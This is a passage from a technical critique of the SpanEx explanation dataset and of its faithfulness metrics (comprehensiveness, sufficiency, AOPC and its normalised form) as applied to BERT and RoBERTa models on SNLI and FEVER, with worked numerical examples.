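Here *w*(*i*, *C*) is the weight of the links between *i* and *C* in both directions, and *m* is the total weight of the graph. The "out" and "in" terms are the total weights of the links leaving and entering a token or community.

The following invented weights add up to 1, so *m* = 1:

| Tokens | Premise to hypothesis | Hypothesis to premise |
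|---|---|---|
| women, men | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| running, walking | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| women, walking | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| running, men | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Women" has 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 going out and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 coming in. For "men", the figures are 0.25 and 0.35. The main possible moves are:

| Move | Actual weight | Expected weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" joins "men" | 0.50 | 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.185 | 0.315 |
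| "women" joins "walking" | 0.10 | 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.115 | −0.015 |
| "running" joins "walking" | 0.30 | 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.085 | 0.215 |
| "running" joins "women" and "men" | 0.10 | 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.240 | −0.140 |

The algorithm therefore puts "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". When no single move brings a gain, it treats each community as one node and tries to merge them. Merging these two would give 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28, so it stops. The two communities are the low-level antonym pairs that the annotators marked.

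The number of communities depends on how heavily the formula counts the expected weight. According to its documentation, NetworkX's *louvain_communities*, a Python implementation, multiplies that term by a resolution parameter γ, and lower values produce larger communities. The formula in SpanEx corresponds to γ = 1. At γ = 0.4, merging the two communities would give a gain of 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.008. All four words would then be in one community, and step 6 would produce four pairs, including ("women", "walking").

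A method that outputs only pairs cannot represent a dangler, because a dangler has no partner. In the neutral version of the example, "for a bus" would either be missing from the explanation or be paired with a premise span that has no clear relation to it.

### Do these attention weights affect the prediction?

The rule for choosing a head assumes that each slice of the final CLS vector comes from one head, but in BERT it doesn't. Each head in a layer produces 64 numbers, and the layer multiplies the combined 768 numbers by a learned matrix, which mixes all the heads. It also adds the vector from the layer below and passes the result through a feed-forward network, which mixes the numbers again. The first 64 numbers of the final vector therefore don't come from the first head alone. Scalar Mix uses the same slices and has the same problem.

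Classifier Weight also ignores the size of the numbers in the CLS vector. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe the label's score as proportional to the sum of sign(*c*ᵢ) × *w*ᵢ, but this is true only if all *c*ᵢ have the same magnitude. For example, a slice with *c* = (0.1, 0.1) and *w* = (2, 2) gets 4 under this rule, and a slice with *c* = (3, −3) and *w* = (1, −1) gets 2. The rule therefore chooses the first slice, even though it contributes only 0.4 to the label's score and the second contributes 6.

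A more basic problem is that the weights in the graph cannot affect the prediction. In the last layer, the attention between "women" and "men" changes only the vectors at those two positions, but the classifier uses the vector at the CLS position, which depends on the attention from CLS to the other tokens. Replacing every last-layer weight between the premise and the hypothesis with random numbers would not change the label or its probability. Attention attribution, which uses gradients, would give each of these links a score of zero.

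The weights may still be informative. BERT calculates them from vectors that the lower layers have built, so two words may attend to each other in the last layer because earlier layers have already related them. But this evidence is indirect and needs testing. Raw attention did well in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, but its results were strongest for ESIM, where the attention between the sentences feeds into the classifier, so they don't establish whether BERT's weights are informative.

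Replacing the attention weights would avoid these problems without changing the rest of the procedure. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that the graph can use any method that scores pairs of tokens. Sun and colleagues later built separate graphs from attention, bivariate Shapley and layer-by-layer attention attribution.

### Adding up link weights or averaging them

SpanEx scores a span pair by adding up the weights of its links. This favours long spans, since two four-word spans have 16 token pairs and two single words have only one. Sun and colleagues say they follow SpanEx but average the scores of the token pairs instead. However, their formula divides the total by the number of tokens in the two spans, not the number of token pairs.

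The next table compares the three calculations when every token pair has the same score, 0.10:

| Span pair | Sum | Average per token pair | Sum divided by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| women / men | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| two women / two men | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| two women are running / two men are walking | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Only averaging over token pairs removes the effect of phrase length on the score. The printed formula reduces this effect, but the longest phrase pair still scores four times as high as the shortest.

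Averaging tends to rank single words above the phrases that contain them. For example, if "women" and "men" have a strong link, adding "two" to each span brings in weaker links and lowers the average. Summing tends to favour longer spans instead, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of formula.

### What the extracted pairs look like

Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared their top three span pairs with the Random Phrase and Part Phrase baselines. The span pairs had significantly higher post-hoc accuracy, which is the model's accuracy when it sees only the selected words, than either baseline. They had slightly better sufficiency but much worse comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction suffers without the selected words.

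The running example suggests one reason for the mixed result. "Women" and "men" are enough for a contradiction, so an explanation that contains only those words is sufficient. Removing them may change little, because "running" and "walking" are still there. However, this doesn't explain why removing randomly chosen phrases did more damage. Part Phrase had the advantage of one span that a human annotator chose, but Random Phrase did not. Perhaps the extracted words were often not the ones the model depended on most. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Louvain algorithm may limit comprehensiveness.

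Span length could also affect the comparison, because the baselines take their span lengths from the human annotations and the extracted spans may be longer or shorter. Longer spans would leave more text in the input when the test keeps only the selected words, and less when it removes them.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also published examples of the top-ranked pair, using Classifier Weight on SNLI, with their own verdicts:

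| Label | Premise | Hypothesis | Top pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A tan girl in a wool hat runs while another person sits (shortened) | A boy runs into a wall | one tan girl / a boy | Correct |
| Contradiction | A family enjoys feeling ocean waves (shortened) | A family is out at a restaurant | feeling / is | Incorrect |
| Entailment | The same family and waves | A family is at the beach | ocean waves / beach | Correct |
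| Entailment | A couple walk hand in hand (shortened) | A couple is walking together | hand / together | Incorrect |
| Neutral | The same couple | The couple is married | a couple / married | Correct |
| Neutral | The same girl and other person | A man watches his daughter leap | girl / daughter | Correct |
| Neutral | The same girl and other person | A man watches his daughter leap | while / watches | Incorrect |

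Some of the researchers' judgments are debatable. They call "ocean waves" and "beach" synonyms, although waves are only a sign of a beach. They see no relation between "hand" and "together", but people who walk hand in hand are together. The method seems to have found a sensible connection in that case but cut the phrase too short. The pairs "feeling" and "is", and "while" and "watches", are harder to defend. In the restaurant example, a reader would expect "ocean waves" to be paired with "restaurant".

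The researchers acknowledge that the spans may start or end mid-phrase, and that the method does not separate high-level from low-level spans. The method also doesn't identify the relation between the two spans. The attention weights would look the same whether "one tan girl" and "a boy" were synonyms or antonyms, and the researchers identified the pair as an antonym by reading it.

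## How is one relation compared with another?

Researchers can use SpanEx's labelled pairs to remove either all the antonyms or all the synonyms from an example and compare the effects on the model. If a model recognises contradictions by comparing opposites, removing the antonyms should hurt its prediction more than removing the synonyms. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use three measures for this comparison, following the GMASK experiments of Chen and colleagues.

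### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy

The measures were designed for explanations that rank words or spans by importance. Let *ŷ* be the label that the model predicts for the full text *x*, and *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) the probability it gives that label. For the top *k* items in the ranking,

comprehensiveness(*k*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without the top *k*),

sufficiency(*k*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | only the top *k*).

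A higher comprehensiveness score is better because it means the model needed the removed words. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because it means the model is almost as confident with the selected words alone. Both formulas measure confidence in the original label, even if the model switches to another one.

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages these drops over growing values of *k*. The table uses invented probabilities for the running example, in which the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for the full text:

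| Top words | Probability without them | Drop | Probability with only them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| women, men | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| women, men, running | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Average (AOPC) | | 0.57 | | 0.25 |

Chen and colleagues divide the total by one more than the largest *k*, which would give 0.43 and 0.19 here. AOPC scores from different papers may therefore differ only because the papers use different formulas.

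Post-hoc accuracy counts how often the model gives the same answer when it sees only the top *k* words. For *M* examples,

PHA(*k*) = (1/*M*) × (number of examples in which the label for the top *k* words equals *ŷ*).

A higher post-hoc accuracy is better, but Chen and colleagues measure it against the model's own prediction for the full text, not the correct label, so a model can score well while being wrong. One of their models was only 68.3% accurate on the paraphrase dataset MRPC, yet every explanation method reached an extremely high post-hoc accuracy on it. They suggest that almost any selection of words reproduced the model's wrong answers. Similarly, if an NLI model defaults to "neutral" whenever it sees a few disconnected words, any explanation of a neutral prediction gets a perfect score.

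### Scoring annotations that have no ranking

SpanEx's annotators marked pairs without ranking them, so there is no top *k*. Ray Choudhury and colleagues instead remove or keep all the pairs of one relation at once. This changes more text for some relations than for others, and the measures tend to rise with the amount of changed text. They therefore divide each score by the number of changed tokens:

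score = [*p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without the relation's spans)] / number of tokens changed.

Dividing by the number of words can reverse a ranking. Suppose that removing one pair of single words lowers the probability by 0.43, and removing a pair of four-word phrases lowers it by 0.70. The phrases have the larger effect, but the words get the higher score, 0.43 / 2 = 0.215 compared with 0.70 / 8 = 0.0875.

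Better phrases could not close that gap. A probability can fall by at most 1, so a set of *n* tokens can score at most 1/*n*, which is 0.125 for eight tokens. In SNLI, antonym spans average 1.09 tokens at the low level and 4.43 at the high level, so a pair of average-length spans can score at most about 0.46 at the low level and 0.11 at the high level. Ray Choudhury and colleagues attribute the lower scores of high-level pairs to extraneous words, but dividing by the number of tokens would favour low-level pairs even if every word in a phrase mattered.

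For sufficiency, the effect of the division depends on which tokens count as changed. Suppose that, in a 22-token text, keeping only two tokens lowers the probability by 0.20 and keeping only ten others lowers it by 0.50. The two tokens are the better explanation because the drop is smaller. Dividing by the number of tokens kept gives 0.10 and 0.05, which makes the ten tokens look better. Dividing by the number removed gives 0.01 and 0.04, which preserves the original order. Ray Choudhury and colleagues divide by the number of "perturbed tokens", which could mean the tokens kept or the tokens removed.

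They also divide post-hoc accuracy, so the published figures are no longer accuracies. For instance, if keeping two tokens preserves 90% of the predictions, dividing by two gives 0.45.

### The two baselines

Removing almost any text can affect a model's prediction, so a drop in probability means little without a baseline. SpanEx has two baselines. Random Phrase removes a randomly chosen span from each sentence. Part Phrase removes one span that an annotator marked and a random span from the other sentence. Part Phrase is a baseline, not a kind of relation, although the result tables list "Part-phrase" beside "Antonym" and "Synonym".

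Random Phrase controls for the damage done by cutting any text. Ray Choudhury and colleagues drew the number of pairs and the length of each span from the same distributions as in the annotations, to keep the amount of text similar. Part Phrase is meant to show whether the model needs both marked spans. If one sentence is enough, replacing the marked span in the other sentence with a random one should make little difference.

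This comparison only works if the random span is in the right sentence. If a model relies on the hypothesis alone, a known problem with SNLI, its prediction will change when "men" is removed from the hypothesis but not when "women" is removed from the premise. In the main SpanEx results, Part Phrase takes its random words from the hypothesis and leaves "men" in place, so the human pair would score higher than Part Phrase even though the model ignores the premise. Taking the random words from the premise instead exposes this shortcut. Ray Choudhury and colleagues report that version in an appendix and describe the trends as similar.

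Ray Choudhury and colleagues write that low-level relations generally beat both baselines, but their tables list baseline scores only at the high level. For contradiction, the tables rank eight items at the high level (six relations and two baselines) and six at the low level. The corresponding totals are six and four for entailment, and seven and five for neutral. A rank of 1/6 at the low level therefore means first among the relations alone.

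The paper doesn't specify which baseline scores the low-level comparison uses. If it uses the high-level ones, it compared pairs of single words with pairs of longer random phrases, and dividing by the number of tokens favored the single words. For example, a random pair of four-word phrases that lowered the probability by 0.70 would score about 0.09 (0.70 / 8), while a pair of single words that lowered it by only 0.20 would score 0.10 (0.20 / 2). The comparisons within the high level don't have this problem.

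### Why beating the baselines does not establish an interaction

Removing two spans measures their joint effect, which can be large even when the second difference is zero. The baselines don't separate the joint effect from the second difference. The next table gives the drop in probability for four invented models, assuming that random spans have no effect. The last three models are the dependent, additive and redundant cases used earlier to illustrate interactions.

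| Model | Human pair ("women", "men") | Part Phrase, random hypothesis span | Part Phrase, random premise span | Random Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only "men" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dependent | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The human pair clearly beats both baselines on the additive model, even though that model has no interaction. On the dependent model, which does compare "women" with "men", the pair's lead over Part Phrase is much smaller, because losing one word is nearly as bad as losing both when a model needs both. A large lead over Part Phrase is therefore evidence that both spans matter, but not that the model relates them to each other.

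Removing all the pairs at once also means that the scores depend on which words the annotators assigned to a relation, but not on how they paired those words. If an annotator had paired "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men" in the earlier example, the test would remove the same four words and give the same score.

### How cutting changes the right answer

Even a model that reasoned perfectly would get uneven scores, because removing words can leave a pair of sentences with a different correct label, or with the same one. The table applies both tests to one example of each label, treating the fragments as ordinary descriptions of one scene:

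| Original label and relation | Sentences after removing the pairs | New label | Text when only the pairs are kept | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, "women" / "people" | Two are running / Two are running | Entailment | women / people | Entailment |
| Neutral, "are running" / "are running for a bus" | Two women / Two women | Entailment | are running / are running for a bus | Neutral |
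| Contradiction, both low-level antonyms | Two are / Two are | Entailment | women running / men walking | Contradiction |

Keeping only the relevant pairs preserves all three labels. Removing them changes the neutral and contradiction labels but leaves the entailment label unchanged, because the remaining words still match. The perfect model would therefore score low on comprehensiveness for a hypernym it had used correctly.

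Part Phrase could even do better in this example. Removing "women" from the premise and "running" from the hypothesis leaves "Two are running" and "Two people are". It is no longer clear from the premise that the two are people, so the entailment is lost. So for entailment examples, a baseline that beats the human pairs is weak evidence against the model, and sufficiency is the fairer test.

As with interaction scores, a drop in probability may reflect the model's unfamiliarity with such fragments. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, list this among the main criticisms of such tests. Another is that the tests resemble explanation methods, so a method that scores words by removing them has an advantage in a test that also removes words.

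In their own experiments, Edin and colleagues replace words with a mask token instead of deleting them. This keeps the remaining words in position, and the token was already part of BERT's pre-training. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed a gentler change, often called soft perturbation. It sets randomly chosen numbers in each word's vector to zero, and the word's importance score determines how many. For a word with an importance of 0.8, the comprehensiveness test zeroes about 80% of the numbers, while the sufficiency test keeps about 80%.

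Soft perturbation retains some information about every word with an intermediate score, and it uses the size of the scores as well as their order. SpanEx's annotations have no scores, so a researcher would have to choose a single proportion of each marked word's vector to erase. Partly erased vectors also differ from the inputs the model was trained on, though less than inputs with missing words do.

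### The range of AOPC depends on the model

An AOPC score of 0.25 can be excellent for one model and poor for another. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removing words from short Yelp reviews and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC. The highest averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. No explanation of the RoBERTa model, however faithful, could reach the highest scores possible for BERT.

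They use four small models to show why. Each has four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1 when every input is present and 0 when all are missing. The last column shows what the same AOPC of 0.60 is worth for each model after normalisation:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | 0.60 after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
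| 0.7(*x*₁ or *x*₂) + 0.3(*x*₃ or *x*₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.7(*x*₁ and *x*₂) + 0.3(*x*₃ and *x*₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 | Not possible |

The second model depends mostly on *x*₃. Removing its inputs in the best order lowers the output by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The first model spreads its weight over more inputs, so its output falls more slowly and its best average is 0.75.

The type of interaction a model uses also affects its AOPC, even though AOPC does not measure interactions. In the "or" model, removing *x*₁ alone changes nothing because *x*₂ can replace it, whereas in the "and" model, removing *x*₁ alone lowers the output by 0.7.

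Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) places each score between the two limits for the same model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC).

Chen and colleagues use a simpler correction in their degradation test, setting the output to 1 for the full text and to 0 when all the text is removed. It would change nothing here, because all four models already give those outputs.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and 20 words have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. A beam of five orders was enough for most datasets, and at that size a 20-word text needs about 2,000 runs of the model. News articles from AG-News needed a beam of 1,000, perhaps because some words have an effect only when they are removed together.

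Normalisation often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On longer Yelp reviews, Kendall's rank correlation between the models' sufficiency rankings before and after normalisation was only 0.47, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For explanation methods, the correlation was 0.97. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across their five datasets, but on SNLI it held for comprehensiveness and not for sufficiency. The comprehensiveness correlation was 0.71 for models and 0.81 for methods, while on sufficiency the ranking of models did not change and the correlation for methods was 0.86.

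Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever researchers compare models, even two copies of one model trained with different random seeds. They list eleven studies that compared models without normalising. SpanEx is not on the list, but Ray Choudhury and colleagues also compare the six models' AOPC scores directly and average over them. Comparing relations within one model is safer but not entirely safe, because AOPC's limits also vary between inputs and different relations occur in different examples.

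NAOPC requires an order for removing tokens, and SpanEx's annotations don't provide one, so it can't be applied to them as it stands. It could be adapted by comparing the drop for a set of marked tokens with the largest and smallest drops for any set of the same size. A 22-token text has 231 pairs of tokens, which is manageable, but 319,770 sets of eight.

Random samples would take less computation. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty compare explanations with matched random baselines and report a win rate, which is how often the explanation beats the baseline, with a confidence interval. They repeat the comparison with several ways of altering the text so that the result does not depend on a single one, such as deletion. The error bars in SpanEx show how much the scores vary between annotators and models, but not how often a random choice of words would do as well. A win rate would show this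 without dividing by the number of tokens, since each set of words would be compared only with sets of the same size.

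## Which relations do the models depend on?

On SNLI, removing antonyms disrupts contradictions far more than removing any other relation, and removing premise-side hypernyms has the largest effect on neutral examples. For entailment, however, removing the synonyms and hypernyms that should justify the label often has less effect than removing random phrases.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested six models: RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large, and two versions each of BERT-base and BERT-large, a "cased" one that distinguishes capital letters and an "uncased" one that does not. They trained each model three times, with different numbers of passes through the data, and kept the best version. The scores are averages over the six models and the three annotators.

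The table gives comprehensiveness scores for SNLI, which measure how much the predicted label's probability falls per removed token. The second column contains antonyms for contradiction, hypernyms in the premise for neutral, and hypernyms in the hypothesis for entailment. The two baselines have scores only at the high level.

| Label and level | Antonym or hypernym | Synonym | Hypothesis dangler | Premise dangler | Part Phrase | Random Phrase |
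|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, low | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Contradiction, high | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral, low | 0.105 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.040 | – | – |
| Neutral, high | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Entailment, low | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.046 | – | – |
| Entailment, high | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

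### Antonyms in contradictions

The antonym score of 0.215 means that removing one pair of single words, such as "women" and "men", lowers the probability of "contradiction" by about 0.43. Low-level synonyms score 0.009, and the two kinds of hypernym score about 0.02 each. The standard deviation of the antonym score across models and annotators is only 0.018, so antonyms' higher score does not depend on one unusual model or annotator.

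Even a model that reasoned perfectly would show a gap like this. Removing "two" from both sentences of the running example leaves the contradiction in place, so the correct answer stays the same. The models may therefore still use matching words to determine that both sentences describe the same scene, despite the low score for synonyms.

High-level antonyms score 0.088, about twice either baseline. Their spans are longer than those of high-level synonyms, which lowers their score per token, so span length does not explain why they score so much higher than synonyms.

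Dividing by the number of tokens also explains much of the gap between the two levels. The low-level antonym score is just under half its limit of about 0.46, and the high-level score is about four fifths of its limit of 0.11. These limits are rough because spans vary in length, but the comparison suggests that removing whole phrases lowers the total probability more than removing single words does.

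The two baselines, Part Phrase and Random Phrase, are harder to interpret. Part Phrase removes an annotated span from the premise and random words from the hypothesis, yet it scores only 0.006 more than Random Phrase. If the models depended on both halves of an antonym pair, removing the premise half should have done much more damage than removing random words. A model that used only the hypothesis would produce this pattern.

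Two facts count against that reading. The annotated span may not have been an antonym, since Ray Choudhury and colleagues do not say that they restricted the baseline to one relation, and only 58% of the high-level pairs that annotators marked in SNLI contradictions are antonyms. The reverse version of Part Phrase, which removes random words from the premise instead, should also have exposed such a model, but the researchers describe its trends as similar.

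### Hypernyms and danglers in neutral examples

For neutral examples, hypernyms in the premise rank first at both levels. Their high-level score is 0.060, compared with 0.036 for Part Phrase and 0.032 for Random Phrase.

The evidence for danglers is much weaker. Only hypothesis danglers justify the neutral label, yet in neutral SNLI examples they score only slightly higher than premise danglers at the low level (0.049 against 0.040, with standard deviations of about 0.01). At the high level, they score lower than premise danglers and both baselines. Ray Choudhury and colleagues say that hypothesis danglers are more important than the baselines in these examples, but this is true only at the low level.

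In FEVER, high-level claim danglers score just 0.003 in neutral examples, although they are the main reason that annotators found for the label. This low score is only weak evidence that the models ignore these danglers, because removing one can leave nothing for the evidence to support or refute. If the claim is "Elizabeth Olsen was born in Nebraska" and the evidence is a list of films, removing "was born in Nebraska" leaves only a name, so a model's prediction is likely to stay neutral. In "Two women are running for a bus", by contrast, removing the dangler leaves a complete sentence that the premise entails.

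Hypernym scores could also reflect word frequency. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that in positive examples, where the premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis tends to have a more common predicate than the premise. Large language models exploited this pattern, and training them on NLI data made them rely on it more. General words are often more common than specific ones, as "cut" is more common than "trim". A model could therefore answer "neutral" because the hypothesis has a rarer word, without recognising that its meaning is narrower. The SpanEx test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because removing both words from the input removes the differences in both frequency and meaning. It is not known whether the six smaller models use the same shortcut.

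### Why entailment is an exception

For high-level entailment, Part Phrase scores 0.076, compared with 0.031 for hypothesis-side hypernyms and 0.029 for synonyms. Random Phrase also scores higher than both, at 0.042. At face value, these scores mean that the models depend less on the phrases that justify an entailment than on randomly chosen text.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues note the exception but do not explain it. It probably arises because removing both halves of a synonym pair removes a requirement of the hypothesis together with the text that met it. This can leave the entailment intact, as in the earlier example with "women" and "people", whereas removing only one half can leave the other unsupported. The comprehensiveness test therefore suits antonyms better than synonyms, since removing an antonym pair usually removes a reason for the label.

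An entailment prediction can remain stable when tokens are deleted from the premise and hypothesis. In one example from *Double Trouble* (2021), a study of explanations for text classifiers, the premise describes two women drinking and smoking at a bar. Only one of the shortened versions changed the prediction to "neutral", and the model stayed highly confident in the others.

Sufficiency scores, for which lower is better, fit this account. When the models are given only the annotated pairs from SNLI entailment examples, hypothesis-side hypernyms score best among the high-level relations, at 0.010, followed by synonyms at 0.013. Both baselines score about 0.03. At the low level, synonyms score best, at 0.011. The matching phrases are thus enough to preserve the prediction, even though removing them has little effect on it.

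The exception may be better evidence than the successes that the models compare the two sentences. Which premise words were missing would make no difference to a model that read only the hypothesis, so Part Phrase and Random Phrase should have similar effects on it. In entailment examples, Part Phrase scores 0.034 higher than Random Phrase.

The strict definition of interaction, the second difference, supports the same conclusion. It equals the sum of the two separate drops in probability minus the joint drop. If removing the premise half alone lowers the probability more than removing both halves, the interaction is positive, unless removing the hypothesis half alone raises the probability enough to cancel it. The SpanEx scores only suggest a positive interaction, because Part Phrase also removes random words from the hypothesis. A model that only checked the hypothesis for unfamiliar words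 would show the same pattern.

Some results do not fit the explanation. For example, at the low level, hypothesis danglers have the highest score for entailment, 0.074. Deleting words from a hypothesis normally leaves less for the premise to support, so the label should still be entailment. Many low-level danglers are fragments that annotators skipped, and the models may have reacted to the broken sentences left by deleting them.

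The reverse version of Part Phrase would be a useful check. Removing the hypothesis half of a pair leaves extra detail in the premise, which does not undermine an entailment, so Part Phrase should lose much of its lead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues plot this version but omit it from their table of scores. If its trends for entailment are as similar as they say, unsupported phrases cannot be the whole explanation.

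### Weaker results on FEVER

To summarise all three metrics, Ray Choudhury and colleagues ranked the relations in 36 comparisons, one for each combination of dataset, label, level and metric. If a label had two relevant relations, they counted the better one. A relevant relation ranked first in 64% of comparisons and in the better half, but not first, in another 31%. They count the remaining 5% as cases in which the relation was not relevant according to the metric.

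These percentages correspond to 23, 11 and 2 comparisons. Counting them by dataset and level shows where the results are weak:

| Dataset and level | Best score | Elsewhere in the better half | Not found relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, low | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| SNLI, high | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| FEVER, low | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| FEVER, high | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The counts come from the paper's detailed table of ranks. Its summary table gives the worst possible sufficiency rank for high-level neutral examples in FEVER, which would count as a third failure.

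Each comparison ranks only four to eight items, and some labels have two relevant relations, so a relevant relation would often rank high by chance. Random rankings would put a relevant relation first in about 30% of comparisons and in the top half in about two thirds. The reported figures of 64% and 95% are clearly higher, but the 36 comparisons are not independent because they use the same models and many of the same examples.

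High-level FEVER pairs do especially poorly on comprehensiveness. Part Phrase ranks first for all three labels. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the annotated spans contain too much extra text and that a simple rule might shorten them.

The way the researchers drew the baselines could add to the problem. The paper does not specify whether they drew the baseline lengths from all four annotated relations together or from one relation at a time. In FEVER, high-level antonyms average 6.48 tokens, but the much more numerous synonyms average 2.49, so baselines drawn from all four relations would average about 3.4 tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens would then favour the baselines over antonyms by nearly two to one. In SNLI the difference would be much smaller, with about 3.6 tokens for the baselines and 4.43 for antonyms.

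### Where the metrics disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give the most different results for high-level entailment in SNLI. The relevant relations rank fifth of six on comprehensiveness but first on sufficiency, as expected if removing a matching pair leaves the label unchanged.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues report that the two metrics disagree strongly in 4% of cases and moderately in 13%. Their summary table contains one strong disagreement and three moderate ones among 12 pairs of ranks, so the shares should be 8% and 25%. The published percentages match a total of 24, which counts the two ranks in each pair separately.

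Danglers often score higher on post-hoc accuracy than the relations that annotators considered relevant. In high-level SNLI contradictions, hypothesis danglers score 0.130 and antonyms 0.109. In neutral examples, hypothesis danglers score 0.256, premise danglers 0.183 and premise-side hypernyms 0.079. Keeping only a dangler leaves one of the two sentences empty, and a model may predict "neutral" simply because there is nothing to compare.

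These scores cast more doubt on the reported span lengths. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.317 per token for claim danglers in FEVER is possible only if the models typically saw about three tokens or fewer, far below the reported average of 19.20. Either the reported length is wrong, or many very short danglers dominate the score.

Some rankings are based on little data. For refuted claims in FEVER, low-level premise-side hypernyms rank first on both sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy, ahead of antonyms, but annotators marked only 10 of them. In SNLI contradictions, annotators marked the same relation 65 times, and its comprehensiveness score is 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.062. Ray Choudhury and colleagues attribute the large variance of hypernym scores to averaging over models and annotators, but the small number of pairs is probably another cause.

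### Differences between the six models

On SNLI, Ray Choudhury and colleagues found no significant difference between the models in how much they depended on the relevant low-level relations. On FEVER, the two cased BERT models depended on these relations least, for both refuted and neutral claims.

The same two models performed badly on the annotated FEVER examples. F1, which here measures how well a model predicts the labels, compares as follows:

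| Model | F1 on the whole test set | F1 on the annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| BERT-large, cased | 87.2% | 46.8% |

RoBERTa-base scored 81.1% on the annotated examples, and the other three models scored more than 83%. RoBERTa-base had a poor comprehensiveness score for neutral claims. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that their method of modelling human decisions correlates strongly with the models' reasoning, because the models that depend least on the human pairs are also the least accurate.

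Part of this correlation arises because comprehensiveness measures the drop in the score of the label that the model predicted, even if that label is wrong. When a model labels a refuted claim "neutral", there is no reason to expect that removing the antonyms will lower that score. Suppose that removing antonyms lowers the score by 0.20 per token when a model correctly predicts a contradiction, and by nothing when it does not. A model that identifies 85% of contradictions would then average 0.17, and one that identifies 47% would average 0.094, although removing antonyms has the same effect on both models' correct predictions. Comparing the models only on examples that all six classified correctly would remove this effect.

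The low F1 scores are hard to explain. The annotated examples are a random part of the test set, except that they leave out claims with several evidence sentences. With more than 3,000 examples, chance alone would change F1 by about one percentage point, not 40. Perhaps the researchers formatted the annotated text differently from the models' training text, in a way that affected these two models most. Whatever the cause, two of the six models in the FEVER averages were often wrong about the examples used to test them, which may have weakened the FEVER results as a whole.

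### Pairs that more annotators marked

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also grouped the relevant pairs by how many annotators had marked them. Pairs marked by all three annotators affected the models more than pairs marked by only one. The researchers call this a strong correlation and a sign that the models "have the same inductive biases as humans".

If this comparison used low-level pairs, as the comparison between models did, some of the groups were tiny:

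| Relation | Marked by one annotator | Marked by two | Marked by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI antonyms | 1,413 | 808 | 329 |
| SNLI synonyms | 661 | 640 | 354 |
| SNLI premise-side hypernyms | 919 | 369 | 23 |
| FEVER antonyms | 1,181 | 483 | 406 |
| FEVER synonyms | 397 | 232 | 102 |
| FEVER premise-side hypernyms | 100 | 15 | 2 |

The groups are large enough for antonyms and synonyms, but two pairs cannot show anything about how models treat premise-side hypernyms in FEVER.

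Even where the numbers are large, the correlation could come from the number of contrasts in each example rather than from a bias that people and models share. If the premise is "Two women are running" and the hypothesis is "Two men are running", there is only one contrast. All three annotators would probably mark "women" and "men", and removing that pair would remove the contradiction. If the hypothesis is instead "Two men are walking", one annotator might mark only the nouns and another only the verbs. The model could keep its answer when either pair is removed, because the other pair still contradicts the premise. Agreement and comprehensiveness would then both be lower. Comparing examples with the same number of contrasts would show whether any correlation remained.

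### Do the models share human inductive biases?

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defines inductive biases as the factors that lead a learner to favour some solutions over others. Under this definition, people and models would have matching biases if they favoured the same solution when their experience was consistent with several.

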